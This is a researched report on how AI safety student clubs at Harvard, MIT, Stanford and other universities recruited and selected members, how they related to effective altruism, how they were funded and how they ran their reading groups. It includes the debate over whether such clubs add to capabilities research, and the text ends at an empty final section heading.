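# What university AI safety groups at Harvard, MIT and Stanford reported about recruiting students

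## Where the groups came from and why they separated from effective altruism clubs

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It includes law and policy work as well as AI alignment, which is technical research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Since 2022, students at a growing number of universities have run clubs that introduce other students to this work and try to recruit some of them into careers in it. Organisers of early clubs at Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford wrote detailed accounts of how they recruited, mostly so that organisers elsewhere could copy what worked. Most of these accounts appeared on two web forums, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong.

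Many of these clubs grew out of student groups for effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find out what helps others most and then do it. Part of that movement had come to see existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, as the most important problem to work on, and advanced AI as a leading source of that risk. By 2022, an EA club at a leading university might therefore spend a good deal of its time on AI. The AI safety clubs took on that work under a separate name.

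### How the clubs began

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) started in spring 2022. Its founder, the undergraduate Alexander Davies, told the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson that he had come across arguments about the dangers of powerful AI while doing machine learning research. He wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had", according to *Undergraduates Ramp Up Harvard AI Safety Team* (Nyandoro, 2023).

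Davies had people to invite because students had already spent a full semester on outreach about existential risk in general. They had handed out *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on the subject, run reading groups and held weekly dinners. Davies and the other organisers then individually emailed the people they knew were interested in AI safety and followed up with each one. Nearly all of them joined. The rough requirement for admission was that a student be considering a career in alignment. Three months after it started, the club had a little over 15 active members.

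That autumn the group, which by then included MIT students, split into two organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), the organisers' own account, reports that more than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week, and that several of them worked close to full time. In December 2022 Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and colleagues including Davies announced the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a non-profit to support this work. HAIST later renamed itself the AI Safety Student Team (AISST).

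Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) began as part of Stanford's EA group. In the year before the split, the EA group had invited more AI speakers to its Monday dinners and had run a local reading group and retreats on alignment. In spring 2022 its organisers decided to split off a sub-group for AI alone, which became SAIA. The idea at first was to keep running the same AI activities under another name. Gabriel Mukobi, SAIA's founder, wanted something much larger and published a plan for the 2022–23 school year that began with mass outreach across the university. In June 2023 he added a note that the group's first year had departed significantly from parts of the plan, so the plan is better evidence of why the organisers wanted a separate club than of what the club did.

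### The reasons for a separate name

The Stanford organisers had noticed two problems. First, emails advertising an AI speaker brought students to dinner whom no organiser had met, and some of them had heard of the club's introductory fellowship, a weekly reading group for newcomers to EA, but had decided not to apply. Second, some existing members felt that Stanford EA was now just about AI and had no room for other causes. A separate AI club seemed likely to help with both problems, because the EA group could return to the question of which problems matter most and the AI group could approach students without what Mukobi called "the direct EA association".

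Mukobi argued that people don't need an EA outlook to work on alignment, and that many students who would do the work well are a poor fit for EA or find parts of it off-putting. The Harvard organisers gave much the same reasons. They expected a club devoted only to AI safety to have a more focused mission and to attract a wider range of people, including those who came because they found the technical problem interesting. Mukobi still wanted students with a decent level of altruism and responsibility, because a club that taught AI to anyone who asked might end up adding to capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful.

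Kuhan Jeyapragasan (2023), in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building), gave two further reasons for separating. The first was that recent scandals had damaged EA's name. The best known was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Jeyapragasan thought the effect on students at top universities was smaller than he had expected, since most of them saw FTX as a story about crypto. The second was that paid organisers, rented offices and workshops at large venues look strange when a group spends in the name of altruism. He thought an AI club could spend the same sums with less need to explain them, even though its motives might be similar to an EA group's.

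### Did the name make a difference?

Jeyapragasan's main evidence came from MIT, where he had helped set up MAIA. AI safety programmes there received about five times as many applications as EA programmes, with what he judged to be similar outreach. Around two dozen students with strong records, including olympiad medallists and experienced student researchers, joined the AI safety programmes, while very few such students joined the EA ones. He believed that Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge had seen roughly the same pattern, with somewhat lower ratios.

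The gap is large, but the programmes covered different subjects. A reading group on AI offers computer science students something that a reading group on how to do the most good does not, and ChatGPT came out that same year. The ratio supports the view that AI programmes draw more technically trained students than EA programmes do. It does not show how many students would have joined the same AI programme if an EA club had advertised it under its own name.

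Georgia Tech's experience is a closer test of that. From February to April 2022, its EA club, founded only the previous August, ran a course based on AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. Of the 33 participants, about 30 had no previous involvement with the club, and about 15 planned to work in AI safety afterwards. So an EA club could attract many outsiders if it offered them a course on AI. Michael Chen, one of the club's organisers, thought that "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computing to the average computer science student, so a separate club could help with marketing, but he did not think it mattered that much overall.

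The figure of 15 records plans at the end of a course, and some participants had already come across AI safety through EA, YouTube or LessWrong before they signed up. There is no count of how many held such plans in February, so we can't tell how many the course persuaded. By 2026, Georgia Tech's students also had a separate group, the AI Safety Initiative, whose organisers published the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*.

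*Branding AI Safety Groups*, a later guide for club organisers, treats the benefit of rebranding as settled and refers to a big jump in applications at groups that dropped an EA-focused brand for an AI safety one. It also tells organisers not to hide any EA involvement. When a reader asked for data, the guide's author replied that groups had been bad at collecting it, and that most of the advice was based on anecdotes from organisers and general knowledge of marketing.

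### Arguments against the switch

Jessica McCurdy (2023) wrote *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* as a counterpart to Jeyapragasan's essay, for organisers considering a switch from EA to AI safety groups. McCurdy pointed out that the successful AI safety groups were about a year old, very well funded, and run by unusually able organisers at top universities, so their results might not last or carry over to an ordinary campus. EA groups had a longer record, which included producing people who went into AI safety. An excellent EA club might therefore produce more such people than a mediocre AI safety club, and an organiser with little technical knowledge was more likely to run a mediocre AI safety club.

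McCurdy also worried that AI clubs might crowd out EA groups. EA groups had already crowded out almost all the separate campus clubs for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. If the same happened to EA groups, students would lose a place to reconsider which problem mattered most, and the movement would have committed heavily to one answer. Jeyapragasan conceded some of this, listing the short track record and small samples among his own doubts and noting that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to EA first and moved to AI later.

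In 2022, one EA organiser raised the more basic objection that a student club, whatever its name, is the wrong kind of organisation for AI safety. The organiser estimated that fewer than 1% of members would ever get a job in the field. Recent hiring rounds for technical researchers at the AI company Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a non-profit alignment laboratory, had drawn about a hundred applicants for each place. The organiser argued that it is hard to sustain a community around work that almost none of its members will do, and that much of the effort spent running one is wasted. On this view, organisers would do better to leave their clubs and build a dedicated recruiting pipeline.

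Another organiser replied that the two employers had listed hardly any firm requirements, which alone would attract many unqualified applicants. Ordinary AI clubs also thrive on many campuses even though good AI jobs are hard to get. That is a fair reply to doubts about whether a club can survive, but a weaker one to the complaint about wasted effort. The objector then suggested that a central online course, with skills workshops shared between universities, could do most of what a successful local club does with far less organiser time. There is a partial answer in Mukobi's plan, where he argued that the field also needed people in policy, security and operations, and that it might have room for many more people of every kind by the time a first-year student graduated.

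### How far the clubs really separated

HAIST's organisers credited the earlier existential-risk outreach with a big portion of the club's success, because it had supplied people who were already interested. One reader of their announcement asked how the club would have done without that outreach. Harvard's experience doesn't show this, since the club never had to recruit on a campus where nobody had done such outreach. Mukobi similarly said he probably wouldn't recommend his plan to a newer community unless it had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. He expected Stanford's EA club to refer any members who took an interest in AI.

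The AI safety and EA groups also had people in common. Jeyapragasan had run Stanford's EA student group before helping found CBAI and MAIA. He thought it was useful for AI safety club leaders to be strongly motivated by reducing existential risk, even if their members were not. He also expected some students to become more sympathetic to EA simply because so many of the people and readings they encountered would come from it.

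HAIST thanked a funder called Worldline for support in its first months, but from 2023 the large sums came through the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), long a main source of money for EA organisations. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* describes a general grant to CBAI that covered the student groups among other things. The page of the same name on Longterm Wiki, a database that copies the funder's records, dates the grant to March 2023. Larger grants for the two clubs themselves followed, beginning with the one recorded in Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023). Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.

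| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | $387,741 | CBAI's outreach and teaching, including the Harvard and MIT groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Office lease for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
| No date given | $143,751 | Office rent for MAIA | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $550,000 | Education and outreach for Harvard students | Good Ventures |
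| December 2023 | $612,470 | Operating costs and office space for MAIA | Good Ventures |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Operating costs of both clubs | Good Ventures |

These grants total a little over $3 million. The October 2024 grant was part of the Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building programme. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA* (2023) lists $7,644,020 under the same programme for a coworking office in Harvard Square. The recipient was a charity that housed several of the main EA organisations. The support has continued, and in 2026 MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* names Coefficient Giving as the club's funder, CBAI as its parent organisation and AISST as its sister group. A student could join one of these clubs with no interest in altruism, but the funders still judged the office as a way of reducing catastrophic risk.

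The movement also helped organisers. *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) set out a plan for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA clubs, to build up a service for AI safety clubs and then make it independent. It calls for a separate public "brand", partly because the Centre's existing programme for organisers was so closely identified with EA. Kairos, which now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups, is a spinout of the Centre.

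### What organisers thought in 2024

By 2024 there were about 70 AI safety groups at universities, and *AI Safety University Organizing* (2024) tried to collect what their organisers had learned. Thirteen groups took part at one stage or another. In June, 13 current and prospective organisers from nine universities met online. Organisers at 11 universities were then asked to write about two pages each on how their club worked, which produced seven retrospectives. These were written separately so that organisers would not simply absorb one another's opinions. In August, around 15 organisers at a workshop voted for or against 21 claims and discussed eight of them. The paper gives a level of confidence for each conclusion and describes the whole as rough early guesses.

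Organisers disagreed about whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA groups, and the statement that they should was marked "uncertain". Those in favour feared that EA would put off students curious about AI, that AI would put off students curious about EA, and that EA's reputation would affect how people saw the AI safety groups. Those against said that members of each club drew motivation from the other, especially where the two shared organisers. Somebody proposed occasional joint events as a compromise. But when the workshop voted on whether it was fine to co-host socials or coworking sessions with the university's EA club, 9 disagreed, 3.5 agreed and 7 wanted to discuss it further.

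The organisers voted 8 to 0.5 for trying to collaborate with a campus AI ethics club and unanimously for working with a general AI club, so their wariness was specific to EA. They were more wary of regular social contact than of occasional shared events. These were the views of about 15 people who already ran AI safety groups. The votes did not include the students whom the EA name is supposed to drive away, though most of the argument depends on them.

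## Whom the groups approached and what they told them

Organisers at Harvard and MIT looked for students who already had technical training. At Stanford, Mukobi planned to write to almost everyone and use the reading groups to narrow the pool.

### Finding students

In autumn 2022 HAIST and MAIA advertised on the course sites, Slack channels and mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and through related degree programmes and student clubs. Davies wrote most of the messages and adapted them to each audience. The organisers also asked students who knew many others from shared problem sets to recommend the programmes to their friends, especially by direct message. According to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, over 230 people applied to the introductory fellowship and about 130 enrolled. The organisers had meant to spend more of the term on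 machine learning skills and research, but the fellowship took up most of their attention because it drew so many good applicants.

Mukobi wanted to email university-wide lists and student groups for AI, policy and entrepreneurship, and to ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their lectures. The messages would invite students of all subjects to an introductory session with free food and books, early in the term, before their timetables filled up. Attendees would watch a talk of about 20 minutes, discuss it in groups and hear that AI safety needed more than technical researchers. They could join a reading group just by leaving a name and an email address.

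Mukobi accepted that recruiting this broadly would attract many students who turned out not to want to work on alignment. He worried more about exceptional students who never heard of alignment and went into finance, technology or consulting instead. He reasoned that if a few people do most of the good in a field, a club that reaches more students will find more of those people.

SAIA departed from parts of this plan but did send the mass emails. In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a student-led AI safety seminar that counted for course credit, and offered free boba tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. Nitasha Tiku described the email in a July 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. By then 100 students had completed SAIA's introductory and intermediate discussion groups.

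Later groups had most success with an approach in between, emailing whole departments. Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* covers Georgia Tech's 2024–25 year, when over 160 people applied to the introductory fellowship. Mailing lists chosen by degree level and major gave the best return on effort, followed by the screens around campus and word of mouth. Lucy and Josh's *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* covers the first year of a club at the University of British Columbia (UBC), where department newsletters were by far the most effective channel. Stalls at two club fairs collected about 100 names but took a long time and often missed the most promising people, and announcements before lectures had little effect. These are organisers' impressions of what brought in applicants, and the channel that brings in the most applicants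 may not bring in the ones who stay.

By 2025 some organisers were also changing their minds about which students to recruit. Yixiong and Parv recommended first-year undergraduates, who are still undecided and can help run the club for several years, and graduate students, who are already qualified. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) argued that AI might make human safety researchers largely obsolete within a few years, so clubs should put graduate students and skilled researchers first. A reader disagreed, pointing out that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of its best work.

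### The technical pitch

HAIST presented alignment to students first as an interesting research problem. Its organisers described their 2022 website as "light on general discussion of existential risk" and heavy on research, partly because they wanted people to come to AI safety out of curiosity as well as a wish to prevent disaster. They also expected research to build members' skills and give them some credibility when they applied for jobs. Finally, they thought a research club attracted new members more easily and had a healthier mood, because its members were doing something about the danger as well as talking about it.

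In the autumn the two clubs kept to this approach, presenting their programmes as a way to explore unusual technical problems that were also extremely important. The organisers thought that it worked well and that other clubs should copy it. They added that the effects of advanced AI on humanity did come up in the fellowship and at social events. Students who answered a technical advertisement would therefore hear about these effects after joining.

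The number of applicants fits the organisers' view, but the clubs also advertised in advanced classes and recruited through networks of friends, so the pitch may explain only some of the applications. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* offers some support for the organisers' view from outside the student clubs. It reports that academics took the subject less seriously when the conversation started from existential risk, and were more likely to find it interesting when the conversation started from the difficulty of controlling AI systems or understanding how they work. Undergraduates may react differently, though, because academics have research programmes and reputations to protect.

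The approach can also attract people who like the technical problems but don't share the worry about AI. An organiser at the University of Southern California (USC), whose club mixed machine learning papers and coding assignments with more conceptual readings, had the impression that students preferred the technical material. But many members were still not convinced that AI posed an existential risk, and the organiser planned to spend more time on that argument. Georgia Tech's organisers also wanted more talks on why anyone should work on AI safety at all. They wrote in the *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that some speakers had explained their own technical papers, which were narrow and hard to follow.

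A former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group thought that even an interesting problem was the wrong thing to offer students. One of the group's posters had invited students to scan a code and talk about AI, and people applied, but talented machine learning students did not. The organiser concluded that ambitious students want to build careers, and cited ML @ Berkeley as a model. About 50 students in that club spent 15 hours a week on projects and courses without pay, some of the projects became published papers, and around 7% of applicants got in. USC's club was already trying a curriculum full of technical projects, and had attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds in its first semester.

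An organiser familiar with the Oxford group's research programme replied that so many students want research projects that a club offering them at the start may fill up with people who care little about safety. The Oxford group therefore put its projects after a reading course. ML @ Berkeley's popularity shows that projects attract able students, but that club was not trying to influence their career choices.

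### How openly to talk about extinction

Organisers who ran these clubs because they feared a catastrophe had to decide whether to mention it in their publicity. In 2022 Michael Chen of Georgia Tech advised new clubs to leave out the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" to look more mainstream. He thought it was easy to make AI safety sound absurd. His own club's publicity had mentioned new research in deep learning and interpretability, the study of how AI systems work inside, as well as making AI safe and beneficial for humanity. Students could tell from this that the course was about safety, but not how large a danger the organisers had in mind.

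A club at the University of Buenos Aires also said little about catastrophe at first and introduced it gradually through the readings. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research and found the subject much bigger than she expected.

Mukobi was much more direct. In a draft invitation from 2022, he told students that advanced AI could arrive in their lifetimes and would probably be bad by default. The September email predicted a world without disease or poverty if future AI systems shared human values, and "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment" if they did not. It did not mention EA or longtermism (the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions now).

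UBC's experience gives organisers a reason to be specific about which risks they mean. The group's founders, Lucy and Josh, defined AI safety broadly, covering bias, misinformation and deepfakes as well as extinction. They meant to emphasise the catastrophic risks, but most of the students who joined cared mainly about present-day harms and kept asking to discuss them more. The founders called the result a tug-of-war. They advised starting small, making large-scale risks part of the club's culture, and only then expanding.

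By August 2024 most organisers had moved away from Chen's advice. At that month's workshop they voted 9 to 0.5 in favour of explicitly mentioning existential or catastrophic concerns in advertising. But they voted 8 to 3.5 against the claim "You should be as truthful as possible in your outreach, including being ~doomy". This claim combines truthfulness with a gloomy tone, so an organiser who believed in complete truthfulness but disliked the tone could reasonably have voted no. Eight organisers wanted to discuss it further. The first vote is also less strict than it looks, because organisers thought a club had a lot of freedom in how to phrase its concern. They considered "risks from advanced AI" acceptable, though it could cover almost any concern about AI.

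The Harvard and MIT clubs now mention extinction from AI themselves, though their wording varies with the audience. In 2026, MIT AI Alignment's introductory page calls it a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI". Its front page, which also advertises free food and a fellowship that requires no background in AI, mentions only reducing "risks from advanced AI", while the mission in its official registration refers to "potentially-existential risks". At Harvard, the headline on the AISST website is about "catastrophic risks from advanced AI", and AISST's *Our Mission* quotes the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hundreds of AI experts and public figures have signed that statement, so a student club that mentions extinction looks much less eccentric than it would have in 2022.

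Leaving the risk out of a poster withholds less than it may seem to if the club's reading group covers the subject, because students find out within weeks and can leave. They may go much longer without hearing of the club's ties to EA, since a course on AI can finish without mentioning it. Those ties matter because they help explain why the organisers chose this problem and whom members are likely to meet later. *Branding AI Safety Groups* rules out "hiding your intentions", and by that standard an email can leave out EA as long as the organisers are open about it when the subject comes up. Students who eat free dinners in a rented office also have some interest in knowing who pays and why. MAIA explains this on its page about itself, though students have to look there to find it.

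### The Washington Post's report

Tiku's article, *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse*, brought the clubs' recruiting to a general audience. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a pipeline of people to fight rogue AI, and that Open Philanthropy's new university fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for the group's costs.

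An Open Philanthropy employee responded to the article's main figures in a comment on the forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups*. The employee said the half billion dollars was roughly the funder's total spending on AI over eight years, if its EA and existential-risk grants were counted as partly about AI. Under 5% of that had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. Someone who took a year off to organise full time in an expensive city might get up to $80,000, but most organisers received far less, and nearly all groups had budgets well below $100,000. The employee described one American club as typical. It spent about $2,800 on food, $1,500 on books, $200 on digital services and $3,000 on a retreat.

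The reply did not refute Tiku's figures as upper limits, but it showed that they did not represent the typical club. The Harvard and MIT clubs were not typical, however, as the size of their grants from late 2023 shows. One forum reader found the article fairly supportive, while another objected to loaded phrases such as "purely hypothetical risk".

Tiku also quoted Mukobi's plan to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", meaning professors who did not think alignment was worth working on. She presented it as a way to guard against "reputational hazards". That was Mukobi's reason, but he meant to hold back only until the club had a more solid reputation, and perhaps until alignment researchers and those building more capable AI had grown less divided. He still intended to ask professors for time at the start of their classes. Postponing an argument with sceptical academics is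 easier to defend than avoiding them for good, but it still meant that SAIA would make its case to students before it tried to persuade the people on campus best able to challenge it.

Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped start the university's Existential Risks Initiative, had a related complaint about the movement's online forums. He noticed that writers there revised their work in response to comments, much as academics do after peer review. He liked how readable the posts were but thought experts hadn't properly vetted them. He described the result to Tiku as "a kind of alternate universe" that left academia out. His criticism was of the forums, but students in the clubs' reading groups were spending hours on the same kind of material.

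Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher whom Tiku also interviewed, made a similar criticism with colleagues in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that the field's recruiting and research reinforce each other, and opened with an imagined student who goes from a campus club to online forums and then to a job at an AI company. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* later found much the same separation from academia among professional researchers. Some had practical reasons for working outside academia. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI.

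Many organisers have since rejected Mukobi's caution about professors. Those polled in 2024 were very confident that most large groups did too little to reach faculty, and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* suggests visiting the office hours of professors who don't answer emails. In 2025–26 Georgia Tech's organisers met individually with about eight professors who were new to them, and at least six faculty members verbally promised to contribute to a research centre for AI safety.

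### Choosing among applicants

Wide advertising brings a club more applicants than it can teach well, and the application form is the first filter. In 2022 Georgia Tech's interest form took one minute, and everyone who filled it in got a free book. The organisers polled in 2024 preferred an application that took at least 15 minutes, even for a programme that would accept nearly everyone, because the effort deters people who would soon have dropped out.

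They also voted 9 to 2 that an introductory fellowship should accept fewer than half its applicants, but recommended setting a standard for skill and motivation rather than aiming for a fixed rate. Most of the programmes that published figures accepted a larger share.

| Programme | Applied | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIST and MAIA, autumn 2022 | over 230 | about 130 (enrolled) | about 57% |
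| UBC, first term | 58 | 32 | 55% |
| Georgia Tech technical, autumn 2025 | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Georgia Tech policy, autumn 2025 | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Georgia Tech technical, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Georgia Tech policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Georgia Tech's acceptance rate for the technical course nearly doubled between the two terms because fewer people applied in spring. A low acceptance rate may therefore reflect the number of places more than the quality of the people accepted. The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* describes selection as noisy. It reports that the group turned away several great applicants in autumn for lack of room, and it recommends running more fellowships when there are enough promising people to fill them.

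Organisers found it harder to agree on what to select for. In the 2024 poll, three respondents agreed that talent should count for more than motivation, so that a technical fellowship might, for example, reject a highly motivated student with no experience of computer science or machine learning. Nine disagreed, and everyone wanted to discuss it. Some clubs had begun to require students to have taken an introductory machine learning course and to be in at least their third year, while others stayed fairly open. Nearly all would make an exception for someone who seemed outstanding.

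The Harvard and MIT clubs now differ in the machine learning background they expect. According to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, the club expects applicants to know the basic concepts of machine learning and has usually accepted around half of the hundred or more who apply each semester. According to MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved*, the club encourages people with machine learning experience to apply but requires no background. Anyone can apply, but MIT students get preference.

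Both clubs are stricter about full membership, which comes with round-the-clock access to an office. MAIA requires applicants to have finished the fellowship or have equivalent experience, and to complete a further application that takes about an hour. AISST, which has had around 95 members, also generally expects applicants to have finished the fellowship, and tells them that it has "a high bar". The organisers at the 2024 workshop all agreed that clubs should be selective about members, hold members-only events and remove inactive members.

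## How the reading groups and retreats worked

Students who got into the Harvard and MIT introductory fellowship in autumn 2022 joined a group of about ten that met for two hours a week. They ate together and had no homework. They read a printed text in silence, discussed it, and then moved on to the next one. They could stop partway through an especially long or difficult text to talk about it, as the organisers suggested for *Toy Models of Superposition*, a research paper on how a neural network can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

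### A course without homework

Like Georgia Tech's, the course was adapted from AGI Safety Fundamentals. The original had seven weekly 90-minute meetings, with reading beforehand. The Harvard and MIT organisers moved the reading into the meetings and extended each one to two hours. They chose shorter texts, which usually took no more than 20 minutes, and dropped the projects and some topics, including AI governance. Students interested in governance could join separate weekly groups.

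The organisers shortened the course as they revised it. It ran for ten weeks that autumn, *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* announced a planned nine-week version, and the version they eventually published had eight meetings. Both clubs' courses still last eight weeks in 2026. MIT AI Alignment now covers AI policy in its introductory course, while AISST leaves it to a separate policy fellowship.

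In spring 2022, members of HAIST's reading group did the reading at home, as is usual. The organisers thought that students understood the texts better in the autumn, when they read during meetings, perhaps because they no longer rushed through the reading beforehand or because they could ask about confusing points straight away. Discussions also improved, since everyone had just read the material. Alternating between reading and talking seemed to keep students alert for the full two hours, which some people worry is too long for a meeting. The organisers also credited good facilitators, smooth logistics and a high bar for admission, so we can't attribute the improvement to the reading format alone.

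The main drawback of reading during meetings was the time it took. Slower readers took about one and a half times as long as faster ones, and HAIST usually waited for the slowest person while the others looked at optional texts. Facilitators had to cut discussions short to get through the material, and a private guide suggested how long to spend on each text and which ones to drop. If a group had very slow readers, the organisers advised starting the discussion before everyone had finished and encouraging those students to look at the texts in advance, which brings back homework for them.

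When the organisers published the course, they didn't know whether silent reading would work online. AISST later used it only at in-person meetings. According to *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, AISST's 2025 summer groups in Boston met for two hours and read during the meeting, while online groups met for one hour and read for about an hour beforehand.

At the August 2024 workshop, organisers voted 9 to 2 in favour of reading during sessions, but many clubs, perhaps most, still assign reading as homework. At the University of Buenos Aires, most participants did read the material before class, but almost nobody did the exercises. The organisers split each class in two at the start, so that people who had done the work could go straight to open questions while the rest heard a short summary.

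Organisers were much less keen on adding practical work. Only 2.5 agreed that even introductory courses should include hands-on work such as coding, and 7 disagreed. Some had found that few students finished coding exercises at home. But when USC's organiser told the Harvard and MIT clubs that coding assignments had been well received there, one of the clubs' organisers conceded that keeping coding out of the introductory course might have been a mistake.

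### Facilitators and the choice of readings

All but one of the facilitators at Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022 had done research on their group's topic. Most were PhD students, and some were full-time researchers. The organisers had signed up most of them over the summer, and thought their experience improved the discussions and gave the programme credibility. Few other universities could have found so many experienced facilitators. Relying on them also left the clubs' ordinary members with less to do. One organiser said most members couldn't lead a group when so many "over-qualified" people were available. By 2026 the facilitators at both clubs were members with research experience, and at AISST they included older undergraduates.

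The organisers used the groups that met early in the week to test the readings. If students got little out of a text, the organisers tried to find a clearer explanation of the same idea before the other groups met. Sometimes they gave different groups different texts and compared the results. Each group had only about ten students and its own facilitator, so the organisers could identify a text that nobody understood but could not reliably tell which of two reasonably good texts was better.

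Running the reading groups and retreats takes a good deal of work outside the meetings. In August 2026, the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) advertised for an *Operations Associate*, a full-time post shared between CBAI and MAIA that paid $84,000 to $90,000 a year. During term, half to three-quarters of the job is for MAIA, and the duties include ordering meals, printing readings and booking rooms.

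### The reading group as a filter

Organisers also used reading groups to decide which students to spend more time on. Mukobi called SAIA's reading group part of a funnel, a series of stages that starts with many students and ends with a few committed ones. He expected many students to find they didn't want to work in AI safety, and was happy for them to leave. He worried more that promising students would leave because they were busy or bored, or felt out of place. To keep them, he planned to group students with similar backgrounds, send reminders before each meeting and have everyone share a written question about the readings with the group.

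Students who finished the course would become core members if they were still interested and the organisers thought they were promising. SAIA would then try to keep nearly all of them through regular individual meetings, weekly coworking sessions and help finding a job in the field.

A filter like this selects for agreement as well as ability. A student who understands the arguments but remains unconvinced is unlikely to want a job in AI safety, so the students who end up running the club will mostly be those who found the readings persuasive. A former president of Columbia's EA club described a similar pattern there. Students drawn to the later weeks of its introductory course, on existential risk and AI, tended to stay, while those who preferred the earlier weeks, on global health and animals, could conclude that the club had no place for them. The former president suspected that most of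 those who stayed had arrived with similar views, and that facilitators had changed fewer minds than it seemed.

At Harvard and MIT, one organiser wanted the course to filter out students who cared about AI but not about safety. Replying to questions under the clubs' update, the organiser said that any advertisement for an AI programme attracts such students, and that many had joined the clubs' research programme. The organiser thought some of them might change their minds, which would be good if they would otherwise have gone into capabilities research, but didn't want to teach machine learning to people who would use it only to make AI more powerful. The organiser advised spending the first few weeks on safety, so that students with no interest in it would leave before the technical material.

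The clubs had attracted students by advertising interesting technical problems, but many fellows' favourite part, recent research on interpretability, came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had already left. The organisers planned to move technical material earlier, which would give students who care only about the technical problems less reason to leave.

Students can also bypass the filter through the clubs' practical training. HAIST's founders had said their machine learning training was meant for students who had finished an introductory safety course. MAIA now runs a bootcamp with CBAI that teaches students to build and study modern AI systems, and the only listed prerequisites are comfort with Python and introductory linear algebra. The organisers may still prefer applicants who care about safety, but applicants don't need to have taken the reading course.

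### Could the clubs do more harm than good?

Mukobi expected close supervision to steer most of SAIA's members away from capabilities research. Organisers would choose students who cared about safety before offering them training, and would discuss the risks of particular jobs with them. But he argued that the club would be worth running even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers. He thought many people already worked on capabilities, and little of their research was good enough to hasten powerful AI. Far fewer people worked on alignment, so a new researcher there was more likely to find something important that nobody had tried.

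He was right that safety was a small field. According to *Building the field of AI safety*, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a 2026 essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, used made-up numbers to show why this matters. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each group, the number of capabilities researchers per safety researcher falls from ten to seven. That is an improvement if safety depends on this ratio, but it may not be if the extra capabilities researchers shorten the time left to prepare for dangerous systems.

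Mukobi's claim that most capabilities research makes little difference is harder to reconcile with his reason for recruiting so widely, which was that a few exceptional people might do most of the good. If capabilities research also depends on a few exceptional people, an exceptional student who goes into it could do far more harm than the average researcher. Another reader of the grantmaker's essay argued that earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so had probably done more harm than good so far. Others replied that anyone who blames these efforts for the companies should also credit them with creating a movement that takes the danger seriously.

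It can also be hard to tell which kind of research someone is doing. In autumn 2022 the Harvard and MIT clubs held a debate about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. The method makes models better behaved, but it also makes them more useful, which gives companies more reason to build them. MAIA lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the places where its members and alumni have worked. Both companies employ safety researchers and build some of the most powerful AI systems, so we cannot tell from an employer's name which side of Mukobi's comparison a person belongs on.

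An even split between safety and capabilities was probably too pessimistic, however. One commenter, who appeared to work for the research training programme MATS, said that eight of its alumni had jobs in safety for every one in capabilities. MATS takes people who have already chosen safety research, so students in their first reading group may be less likely to end up in safety. But some of the students who went into capabilities after joining a club would have done so anyway. Mukobi's argument is therefore fairly convincing for a typical recruit, but weakest for the exceptional students he most wanted to find.

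### What members got

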